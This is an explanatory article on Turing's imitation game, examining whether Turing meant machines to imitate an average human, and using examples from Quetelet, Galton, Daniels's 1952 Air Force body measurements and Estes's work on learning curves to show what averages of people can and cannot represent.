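# Turing's imitation game and the average human as a target for machine behaviour

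## How the imitation game works

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is a test of whether a machine can think. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an article in the philosophy journal *Mind*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a machine and a person (the human witness). The machine tries to pass for human, the witness tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator then says which is which. Under Turing's proposal, a machine can think if it fools interrogators often enough.

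Turing did not fully specify whom the machine should resemble, and people vary greatly in how they talk, what they know and how well they do arithmetic. Those who later built or judged such machines often had a typical or average person in mind, sometimes without saying so. Some recent work models one particular person instead.

### The chess experiment of 1948

Turing had already described a version of the game in 1948, at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and never saw published. In that version, the players communicated only in chess moves, and the machine was a "paper machine", a person following written rules with pencil and paper.

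*Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) reproduces Turing's description of the experiment, which needs three people. A and C are "rather poor chess players". B operates the paper machine, which plays "a not very bad game of chess", and should ideally be both a mathematician and a chess player so that working through the rules does not take too long. C plays against either A or the paper machine, with the opponent in another room. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which one he was playing, and said he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself.

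Turing did not explain why the players should be poor. Łupkowski's explanation for C, the judge, is that a chess expert would recognise the machine too easily. This fits the remark Turing uses to introduce the experiment, which Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, considers the key to it. Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that an observer who has found out the rules behind its behaviour will stop regarding it as intelligent. For A, the human opponent, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) offer a more speculative reason in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. Weak players find their moves largely by searching through possibilities, while strong players rely on positions they recognise, so a machine that also searches will look more like a weak player. If so, Turing made the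 comparison closer by choosing a human whose play resembled the machine's.

### The game of 1950

The 1950 version begins with three people, a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator knows A and B only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. A tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are nine inches. B tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although typing "I am the woman" doesn't help because A can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly "as often" as before.

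Turing wanted the two rooms connected by a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire) so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, who also may not see or touch the players. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The conversation can cover almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the sum is given as 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the article he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

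In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing described a variant in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player and decides, without a second player for comparison, whether it is a machine. Turing included some real men among the players because jurors could otherwise say "machine" every time without thinking.

Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering that question directly would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, he argued, the answer would have to come from a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He could describe the game in "relatively unambiguous words", and people could in principle play it. He allowed only digital computers to take part as machines, but was much less careful about specifying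 which people could take part.

### The people in the game

Turing's 1950 forecast of how well machines would do refers to an "average interrogator" asking the questions, and in 1952 he wanted a jury "who should not be expert about machines" (quoted in Łupkowski). Other writers have preferred a harder game. In *The Imitation Game*, Bishop describes a "strong" version in which an expert interrogator talks to the players with no set time limit.

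The machine plays against a human witness, who is a woman when the 1950 article begins and "a man" some pages later. The choice of witness affects the result because the interrogator compares two sets of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists this player's skill among the factors that determine how significant a machine's success is, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the witness's age or linguistic ability can make the machine's task easier or harder. For instance, a program that writes stilted English will stand out less beside a witness writing in a second language.

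Commentators have disagreed about whom Turing meant the machine to imitate. If the machine simply takes the man's part, perhaps it should pretend to be a woman, as the man did. Bishop finds two versions of this literal reading, one in which the machine's opponent is a real woman and another in which the opponent is a man who is also pretending. Piccinini (2003), in *Turing's Rules for the Imitation Game*, argues firmly for the standard reading instead, in which the machine imitates a human being of either sex. Copeland (2004) agrees in an introduction to Turing's article, pointing out that Turing later gave the witness's part to a man, and that in 1951 he wrote simply of a machine that could "imitate a brain". Most experimenters have followed the standard reading.

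"A human being" as a target could mean people in general or one particular person, and the two call for different models. A population-level target is the pooled behaviour of many people, and a model fitted to it does not distinguish between them. An individual-level target is one identified person, and a model of that person succeeds by matching what he or she does. A machine in Turing's game does not have to match the witness or an average of people exactly. It only has to come across as a plausible person, because the interrogator does not know the players beforehand.

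### Three ways to keep score

Turing did not specify how many games to play or how long each should last, and he was not explicit about what score counts as a pass. Three scoring rules have since appeared in the literature.

One scoring rule uses the man-woman game as the benchmark. Experimenters play both games many times and count the wrong identifications in each, and the machine passes if interrogators are wrong at least as often with the machine as with the man. Copeland and Proudfoot both read Turing's "as often" this way. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, defend the design as fair because the man and the machine are both pretending to be something they are not, and the woman is a neutral point of comparison. Their defence works best if the machine is also pretending to be a woman. On the standard reading, the interrogator has to tell a man from a woman in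 one game and a machine from a human in the other, and it is less obvious why the error rate in the first should be the pass mark for the second. The rule also takes more work because it doubles the number of games. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran 37 games of each kind, and their interrogators did no better than chance at telling the men from the women.

Another rule comes from Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since treated this figure as a pass mark. The University of Reading, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), stated the rule in reverse, so that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per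 cent of the time in a series of five-minute conversations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this confuses the test with a prediction about it, and that the percentage and the time limit are both adjustable. Turing's later estimate fits the objection. In 1952 he thought it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass the unrestricted test, which would be strange if his fifty-year forecast had been about passing, though he may simply have grown more cautious. Bishop observes that Turing might have meant five minutes in all or five minutes with each player.

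Most recent versions of the game use indistinguishability as the rule. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the human. When interrogators choose between two players, this means they pick the machine as the human half the time, as they would by guessing. Interrogators who are guessing out of boredom or confusion will produce the same 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could tell it from a person, which they usually could.

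The 50 per cent mark applies to the three-player game. An interrogator who meets only one player at a time can call everyone human, so a natural comparison is how often interrogators call real people human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, a 2023 experiment of this kind, they did so 66 per cent of the time. The language model GPT-4 passed the 30 per cent mark but fell short of 66 per cent.

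An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose interrogators play 100 five-minute, three-player games with one machine and make the wrong identification in 36 of them. Suppose also that two groups of men have played 100 man-woman games each, and that one group was much better than the other at passing for women.

| Scoring rule | Wrong identifications needed in 100 games | The machine's total | Result |
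|---|---|---|---|
| Man-woman benchmark, unconvincing men | 20 | 36 | Pass |
| Man-woman benchmark, convincing men | 52 | 36 | Fail |
| 70 per cent forecast as pass mark | 30 | 36 | Pass |
| Indistinguishability | About 50 | 36 | Fail |

The machine did the same thing in every row. Only the men change between the top two rows, so under the man-woman benchmark, whether a machine passes can depend on how well the men pretend to be women.

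To interpret "about" in the bottom row, experimenters who use the indistinguishability rule usually test whether the machine's score is significantly below half, meaning too low to put down to luck. Interrogators who guessed would make 36 or fewer wrong identifications in 100 games only about three times in a thousand, so this machine fails. But if they had played only 20 games and been wrong in 7, nearly the same rate, guessing would produce a score that low about 13 per cent of the time, and an experimenter who relied on this test alone would have to pass the machine. A small experiment makes the rule easier to satisfy, which is one more reason to include a weak program like ELIZA as a check.

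### What a pass would show

Turing offered success in the game as sufficient for thinking, but did not claim that it was necessary. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and so fail the game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that nobody need be troubled by it if a machine did play the game well. Copeland concludes that Turing cannot have been defining thinking, and compares success in the game to spontaneous breathing, which shows that someone is alive even though a person may be alive without it. In the 1952 broadcast Turing said outright that he did not want to give a definition.

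It is disputed whether success in the game is even sufficient to show that a machine thinks. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle store a reply to every possible course of a conversation and look up its next line. It would fool everyone, but presumably it would not be thinking. Copeland answers that such a machine is possible only in an imaginary world, and that Turing was making a claim about the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that supports Copeland's answer, which found that a table for 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10 to the power of 22,278 entries.

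An unthinking program could still pass in other ways, and the encyclopedia makes only the weaker claim that success makes intelligence more probable, especially when the games are long and numerous and the other players are skilled. Failure is much weaker evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, so an interrogator could expose it by asking whether it was a machine.

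## Which human Turing had in mind

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) makes the fullest case that Turing's target was the average human. Kabbach argues that Turing wanted machines to behave with normal human intelligence, mistakes included, rather than the exceptional kind people usually mean when they call someone intelligent. The case depends on a few remarks Turing made between 1943 and 1952, most of which have more than one plausible reading.

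### Passages that point to an average human

The earliest remark dates from 1943, when Turing was visiting Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. According to his biographer Andrew Hodges, Turing told colleagues there that he did not want a powerful brain, "just a mediocre brain", something like the company president's. Kabbach thinks this makes Turing's aim explicit. The remark is decent evidence that Turing was not trying to build a genius, but it only weakly supports anything more exact, because it was a joke about the boss, reported second-hand, and he made it five years before he described any version of the game.

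In the 1950 article, Turing considers whether a machine might do better with some strategy other than imitating a man. He doubts that another strategy would make much difference, and assumes that the best one is to give answers that would "naturally be given by a man". This excludes answers that no person would give, but it doesn't specify which man the machine should imitate. A poet and an accountant, for example, would naturally respond differently to a request for a sonnet.

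The wrong sum among Turing's sample questions rules out a perfect calculator as the target, but not an exceptional human. The answer is exactly 100 too low, as happens when someone forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds. Turing cared about the kind of mistake as well as the number of them. He suggests that the machine make arithmetical errors on purpose, and adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of error. Kabbach concludes that the machine has to make the mistakes that normal people make, but exceptional people also forget to carry now and then. Turing's remark in 1947 that a machine cannot be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible also rules out only a perfect calculator, since no human being is infallible.

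Turing gives two accounts of where the machine's mistakes should come from. In one, the programmer puts them in to confuse the interrogator. In the other, near the end of the article, they arise "in a rather natural way" in a machine that learns from a teacher, because learned processes never give completely certain results. Turing noticed the mismatch and told the reader to reconcile the two passages. Gonçalves favours the learning account in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), and holds that a machine does not qualify for the test if engineers built it specifically to pass. Turing said in 1951 that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically produced an intended result. But in the 1952 broadcast he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including pausing before an answer and making spelling mistakes, so he did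 not consistently apply a rule as strict as Gonçalves's.

The source of a machine's mistakes affects the choice of target. A programmer who puts mistakes in has to decide whose to copy, but a machine that learns will make mistakes that depend on how it was taught.

### Passages that point elsewhere

Turing's imaginary players differ too much to be one person. The one who gets the sum wrong also declines to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry") and takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate in one move. Later in the article, Turing imagines an oral examination of a witness who has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The witness explains why "a spring day" would not scan and why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, then answers a question about Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, describes this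 second player as a machine posing as an enlightened English individual. Turing evidently thought that either player could pass for human, and he called neither typical.

In another passage, Turing considers a target well above the typical mind. He compares minds to atomic piles, in which a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and keeps growing if it is large enough. Most human minds, he suggests, are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may respond with a whole theory. Turing then asks whether a machine can be made supercritical, which would put it in that minority. He admits that the comparison is not a convincing argument, but it shows that he hoped for such a machine.

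He also chose the humans in the game to suit the machine. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the game satisfactorily took more than a billion binary digits of storage, "at any rate against a blind man". He believed that the brain probably uses most of its storage for visual impressions, so a blind opponent would presumably be easier to match. The poor chess players of 1948 also made the machine's task easier. Proudfoot notes in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum) that the tricks Turing allowed in 1952 would let a machine evade awkward questions by pretending to be a foreigner who knows little about local culture. A machine that could choose whom to imitate might do best by choosing someone unusual.

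### The "average interrogator"

In the 1950 article, Turing calls only the interrogator average, in his forecast about five minutes of questioning. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that he chose an average human as the target. His dismissal of a Gallup poll is weaker evidence because it concerned only the meanings of words. He did not object to counting verdicts in the game itself, and he says in the same article that experimenters could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right.

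Copeland has the simplest reading of the phrase. In a passage that Kabbach quotes, he takes "average" to mean that the interrogators should not be computer scientists, psychologists or anyone else whose training would make them better at the task than most people. The evidence for this is Turing's request in 1952 for a jury of non-experts. The reading assumes that Turing meant the same thing in 1950. He probably did, but he had changed other parts of the game by 1952, so this isn't certain. Turing also mentioned only experts on machines, and Copeland added the psychologists.

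Gonçalves suggests two reasons for not using experts as interrogators. First, experts would be biased against the machine if, as Turing thought, people stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it works. Second, Turing expected "general educated opinion" to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, and ordinary interrogators would reflect that change better than specialists.

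Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) applied the non-expert reading in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They took the 1952 remark to mean that participants should know nothing about the game and have no expertise in AI, so they excluded people in the computer science and philosophy departments from the games with a computer. They applied this rule to the human witnesses as well, although Turing's remark was only about the jury. Most of the participants were students, and the experimenters told the language model to play a student at the same university with a gender-neutral name, so that it would come across as a generic human. When the judges, the witnesses and the machine's character all come from one pool, it is easy to lose track of which of them was supposed to be average.

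Kabbach reads "average interrogator" as a statistical abstraction, the result of pooling many verdicts so that individual quirks cancel out. Kabbach's evidence is that Turing uses the singular, mentions compiling statistics, and in 1952 has each jury judge many times. Psychologists treat their subjects in much the same way, a habit Kabbach traces to the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet.

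The two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that ten ordinary people act as interrogators, and that five of them always identify the machine correctly while the other five do so 40 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 70 per cent, so on Kabbach's reading Turing's forecast has come true. But none of the ten has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so if an average interrogator is an actual person, it is much less clear that the forecast has come true.

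The grammar does not settle the matter, because "an average reader" usually just means an ordinary reader. In 1952 Turing asked for "a considerable proportion" of the jury to be taken in, which sounds more like counting people than averaging their scores. Kabbach accepts that both readings could be right. It is also risky to read too much into one adjective. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing writing the article quickly and with enjoyment, as propaganda more than as philosophy, and sometimes giggling as he read parts of it aloud.

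We can't infer anything from either reading about the person the machine imitates. To get from an average judge to an average target, Kabbach needs the further premise that interrogators call a player human when the player seems normal to them. If so, every player has to seem normal to win. Close reading can't test this premise the way experiments can, because it is a claim about how interrogators behave.

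### Reactions and stereotypes

Proudfoot's reading makes the interrogator still more important. Some philosophers hold that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Proudfoot thinks Turing treated intelligence similarly, so that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. On this reading, the game measures the observer's reaction as well as the machine's behaviour. This fits Turing's 1948 remark about "our own state of mind and training" and the wording of the 1950 question, which is about how often the interrogator will decide wrongly.

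One objection is that some interrogators are gullible. Kabbach answers that Turing never relied on a single judge. Proudfoot answers that the three-player game provides a control, because an interrogator who tends to see human qualities everywhere will see them in both players. On Proudfoot's account, "average" specifies the normal observer. The criterion does not mention a target human, so which human the machine should imitate remains open.

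The target Gonçalves describes is a stereotype, not an average. He starts from the fact that Turing kept changing the players. The 1950 article pairs a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with a man, and a machine with another machine. Gonçalves argues that the question in all four pairings is whether one player could imitate the intellectual stereotypes associated with the other player's type well enough to deceive the interrogator, despite their physical differences. The type can be as broad as "human being" or as narrow as one likes, and in his 2025 article he writes of "a chosen human type".

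A stereotype is what people expect of a group, while an average summarises what its members are like. When the man in Turing's opening game lies about his hair, he needs an answer that the interrogator will accept as a woman's, whether or not nine inches was the average length of women's hair in 1950. Kabbach ends up close to this view, conceding that the game captures expectations of normal behaviour rather than normal behaviour itself, because the human players are also trying to win.

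Gonçalves also argues that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and never meant anyone to recruit players. This is harder to accept, because Turing had tried a version of the chess game himself and wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes those words to refer to building a learning machine. The point about types does not depend on whether Turing wanted anyone to play the game, because the pairings are in the article.

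### What even the dullest person can do

Gonçalves also explains why Turing moved from chess to conversation. In 1948 Turing called learning languages "the most human" of the activities he was considering for a machine, but he stayed with chess because he thought language learning depended too much on sense organs and movement. In October 1949, at a seminar in Manchester, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test because its rules can be fully specified.

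Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the same university, had given a lecture that June in which he treated speech as what separates people from animals. He also discussed Grey Walter's proposed mechanical tortoises. One of them might fool a credulous audience, he said, but a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves thinks this is where Turing got the idea of setting the imitation beside the real thing, and of starting with a game about men and women.

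Jefferson gave Turing a copy of the lecture. One of the passages Turing marked in pencil was about the French philosopher René Descartes and his point that a parrot never uses words to express thoughts of its own. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes had argued that a machine might produce words but could never arrange them to suit the meaning of what people said to it, "as even the most dull-witted of men can do". The marked copy is evidence that Turing knew of this line of argument shortly before he wrote his article, although the passage is Jefferson's summary and not Descartes's own text.

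Descartes's standard is a minimum, an ability that he thought every human being has, even the least clever. It would stay the same if everyone else became twice as clever, whereas an average would rise. A minimum also suits Turing's use of the word "think". As Kabbach notes, several commentators point out that Turing was asking whether machines have the capacity for thought at all, not whether they have more or less of it than somebody else. If thinking is a capacity that all people share, the average person represents it no better than anyone else.

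But Turing's game requires more than Descartes's minimum. A machine that converses sensibly and adds instantly would meet that minimum and still lose the game, because the interrogator would notice how fast it adds. The machine has to be good enough to pass for a person, but not so good that no person could match it. A wide range of people fall within those limits, including the player who cannot write poetry and the one who discusses scansion. The average person does too, and imitating someone unremarkable may be a sensible way to avoid attention. Turing's texts give some support to that strategy, but not to the stronger claim that he made the average person the standard.

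### Imitating one particular machine

The least discussed of the four pairings, between two machines, has an individual target. It appears in the 1950 article's section on what Turing calls discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions. It clicks round to the next position once a second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights up in one of the three. Two tables describe the wheel completely: one gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and the other shows whether the lamp is on in each position. Anyone who has the tables, and knows where the wheel started and how the lever has moved since, can work out what the lamp will do at every later moment.

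Given the tables of any discrete-state machine, and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can do the same working out and produce the same outputs as that machine. Turing imagines an imitation game in which the original machine is the witness and the computer is the imitator, and he concludes that the interrogator could not tell them apart. The same computer can imitate different machines, but it must be "programmed afresh for each new machine which it is desired to mimic".

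Pooling would not work here, as an example with two wheels shows. Suppose the wheels are identical except that the lamp lights in the second position on one and in the third position on the other. A model fitted to both would have the lamp on half the time in each of those positions. This describes the pair correctly, but neither wheel behaves that way, and an interrogator who watched a few turns would see the difference.

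Nobody has such a table for a person, and Turing accepted that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". His answer to this objection involves another individual target, the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, he says, but it could give "the right sort of answer". If the interrogator asks for the value of pi, the computer might choose at random, with these probabilities:

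| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers is 3.1406, which is not on the list, so a computer that always gave the average would be caught at once. A computer that always gave the most common answer, 3.14, would be caught a little later, because if each answer is an independent draw, the analyser would give 3.14 ten times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. To imitate even one machine of this kind, the computer has to vary its answers as much as the machine does.

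Turing applied the same thought to brains in a letter of about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, which Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that if neurons follow processes involving chance, a large and fast enough computer could calculate "random samples" of the behaviour of anything made from them. He added that nobody would ever make a man in this way, and that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus". A random sample of a person's behaviour is something the person might well have said, so a model could produce good samples but be poor at forecasting what the person will say next.

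### Learning a rule from the replies

The wheel is easy to copy because its tables are known. Anyone modelling a person has to work backwards from what the person does. Turing argued that working backwards from behaviour can be extremely hard even with a small machine. He was replying to people who said that humans cannot be machines because their behaviour follows no complete set of rules. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He agreed that no list of rules of conduct could cover every situation, but he thought that nobody could ever say they had searched long enough to conclude that there were no laws of behaviour.

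Turing argued that failing to find a rule behind someone's behaviour does not show that there is none. To support this, he described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which certainly followed a rule. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing had just mentioned a thousand years as a reasonable time to search for such a rule, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the program's replies to predict its response to "untried values". At two seconds a reply, a search of that length would yield about 16 billion replies, which covers fewer than two in every million of the possible questions.

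Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, extend the argument to neuroscience. They credit Turing with a wager that working out the program would take at least a thousand years, and with the view that the brain must be harder still because it has tens of thousands of inputs and does more complicated things with them. This goes beyond the 1950 article, where Turing drew only the negative conclusion. They add, however, that an investigator who could measure electrical charges inside the Manchester computer would have far fewer possibilities to consider. They recommend modelling limited functions, or looking for basic principles of how the brain works, before trying to model the whole brain.

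The difficulty with identifying Turing's program is probably that nobody could search through all the candidates, not that there is too little data. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, there are about 10^301 possible programs of that size. Each sixteen-figure reply could in principle rule out all but about one in 10^16 of the remaining candidates, so about 19 replies might be enough to identify the right one.

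With a person, the data may well run out first. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one binary digit. Turing thought a billion digits of storage should be enough to play the imitation game. Collecting that many from one person, at one answer a second without sleep, would take more than thirty years.

In other respects people are easier to model than Turing's program. The program may give completely unrelated replies to two neighbouring sixteen-figure numbers, whereas someone who enjoys one Dickens novel will probably enjoy another. Much of what a person's billion digits would have to hold, such as the English language, is common to millions of other people, so a modeller can learn it from them. The modeller needs the individual only for what sets that person apart, and nobody knows in advance how much that is. A model may reproduce every answer a person has already given and still be wrong about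 the next one, so the modeller has to test it on answers that were not used to build it.

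## What an average of people can and cannot represent

"The average human" can mean a person near the middle on every trait, the mean of many people's behaviour, the most common behaviour, or the whole distribution. A machine that matches one of these will often miss the others. Suppose 100 people report how many cups of coffee they drank yesterday. Forty drank none, 15 drank one, 20 drank two, 15 drank three and 10 drank four. A machine that always answered "none" would match the most common answer but miss the mean, which is 1.4 cups.

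| Meaning of "the average human" | In the coffee example |
|---|---|
| A person near the middle on every trait | Someone who drank one cup, and who is also near the middle in height, income, vocabulary and so on |
| The mean of many people's behaviour | 1.4 cups |
| The most common behaviour | No coffee |
| The whole distribution of behaviour | None with probability 0.40, one cup with probability 0.15, and so on |

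If an interrogator asked the question in an imitation game, "1.4 cups" would give the machine away at once, as would the mean of Turing's answers for pi. "None" would be fine from one machine, but a hundred copies that all said "none" would look nothing like the hundred people. Drawing at random from the distribution works, as it did for pi, but the machine has to draw a whole person rather than a new answer to each question. Otherwise it might say that it drank four cups and, two questions later, that it can't stand coffee.

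### From an ideal to a mediocrity

Adolphe Quetelet, who made the average person an object of science, was an astronomer as well as a statistician. Astronomers who measure the position of a star many times get slightly different results, and they take the mean because the errors tend to cancel out. This works because the star has one true position. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, describes how Quetelet applied the method to people in 1835, treating the differences between them as accidental and the mean as the effect of a constant cause.

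Measuring a thousand people once each is different from measuring one star a thousand times. Armatte (2010) argues in *Statut de la Dispersion* that Quetelet confused the two, and that this confusion allowed him to found what he called social physics. Hacking (1990) writes in *The Taming of Chance* that the mean of such a population is not a real quantity, and that Quetelet turned it into one. His chapter *Regimental chests* opens with a question from 1844, whether a nation has a typical man. If it does, measuring all its men would give the same spread of numbers as measuring the typical man many times with imprecise methods.

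Quetelet at first considered the average man a fiction, but later treated him as a real type. According to Jahoda, Quetelet's average man was the most moral, intelligent, artistic and beautiful of men, so anyone who differed from him was worse.

Francis Galton, the English scientist who founded the eugenics movement, kept Quetelet's bell-shaped curve but not his view of the average as an ideal. He was interested in the whole curve, especially the rare geniuses at the top. He divided people into grades of mental ability and called the large group in the middle "mediocre", describing them as the sort of people one meets at provincial gatherings. Kabbach places Turing's joke about wanting a "mediocre brain" in this tradition, though Turing was aiming for the middle.

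Galton complained in *Natural Inheritance* that statisticians usually stopped at averages. He compared them to a man from a flat English county who thought Switzerland would be better if its mountains were thrown into its lakes. "An Average is but a solitary fact", he wrote, and he added that one more fact is enough to produce nearly the whole distribution. This is true if the measurements follow the bell-shaped curve, because the average and one measure of spread determine the rest. It works well for heights, but not for the coffee drinkers, whose most common answer is at one end of the scale.

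Everyday talk about what is "normal" still mixes the average with the ideal. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe describe a study in which one group guessed the average amount of television people watch in a day, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the other two, as it did for many other quantities, including weekly exercise. A machine that reported average viewing habits might therefore strike an interrogator as watching slightly more television than a normal person does.

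### Looking for an average man among 4,063

The US Air Force measured the bodies of its flying personnel in 1950. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the records of 4,063 of these men to see whether any of them was approximately average on all of ten measurements that matter in designing clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which for height meant roughly 174 to 178 centimetres. Most of the ten ranges included between 24 and 31 per cent of the men, although the range for neck size included 42 per cent.

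Daniels first removed everyone whose height was outside the band, then everyone left whose chest was outside the band, and so on. The middle column below gives his counts. The right-hand column, calculated from his figures, shows how many men would remain at each step if the ten measurements were unrelated.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected if measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
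| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Chance alone would predict the final zero. If every band held 30 per cent of the men and the measurements were unrelated, the proportion inside all ten would be 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Among 4,063 men, the expected number would be 0.02. But the measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, so more men remained after most of the steps than the right-hand column predicts, though none remained after all ten.

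Daniels admitted that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, and wider bands would have let some men through. But for half of all people to pass ten unrelated tests, each band would have to cover the middle 93 per cent, so someone taller than 95 per cent of the population could count as "average". Daniels also examined 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted nine steps. Only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the population, with 29 below that range and 9 above it.

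He advised designers to use the distribution instead. A doorway as high as the average man would make about half of men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95 per cent of them through upright.

People differ in far more than ten ways when they talk, so a machine that gave the average answer to every question would be imitating somebody who almost certainly doesn't exist. An interrogator with five minutes might not notice, because they could ask about only a few traits.

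### Smooth curves from sudden jumps

Averages can also hide how people change. The psychologist William Estes examined this problem in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956), when psychologists often averaged many learners' scores into a single learning curve. These curves usually rise smoothly, but they would do so even if every learner went from failure to success in one jump, provided that the learners jumped at different times. A smooth average curve therefore does not show that each learner improves gradually.

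Suppose each learner gets a task wrong every time until they learn it, and right every time afterwards. On each trial, a learner who has not yet learned the task has a 25 per cent chance of doing so. After one trial 25 per cent of a large group will have learned it, after two trials 44 per cent, after three 58 per cent, and after eight 90 per cent. Plotted on a graph, these figures make a smooth curve that gradually levels off. No individual learner follows that curve, because each one's success rate stays at zero until they learn the task and then jumps straight to 100 per cent.

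Suppose instead that everyone learns gradually, and each trial removes a quarter of the errors a person still makes. The averages are again 25, 44 and 58 per cent, and the two curves are identical at every trial. More learners would make the average more precise but would not help to decide between the two accounts.

In *Application of model to PA learning*, Bower proposed a model of sudden learning for experiments in which people memorise pairs of items. Each pair goes from unlearned to learned in a single step, with the same probability on every trial. To test such a model, researchers have to look at individual records, particularly each learner's responses before their last error. Those responses should show no improvement if learning is sudden, because the learner is still guessing, but should get better if learning is gradual.

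*A fundamental property of all or none models* reports tests of this kind on data from seven experiments, in which children learned concepts, adults learned pairs and probabilities, and rats learned a maze. The results substantially supported sudden learning, but some of the curves for responses before the last error were not flat. *Averages can conceal how people and science learn*, in Science News, describes a Cambridge study of preschool children learning that other people can have false beliefs. Many of them moved forwards and backwards along the way instead of improving smoothly or in a single jump.

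Estes still saw uses for averages. A researcher with a theory about individuals can work out the average curve it implies, and reject the theory if the observed average is different. Averaging also preserves some shapes. If everyone improves along a straight line, for example, the average is a straight line too. But it is still a mistake to infer the shape of one person's curve directly from the group's.

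### When a group result holds for one person

Quetelet made a similar mistake about crime. He noticed that the number of crimes of each kind changed little from year to year, and explained this by giving the average man some disposition towards crime. According to Jahoda, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim objected that for something as rare as suicide, any one person's probability is close to zero. He thought individual dispositions varied too much to explain the steady totals and looked for the explanation in society instead.

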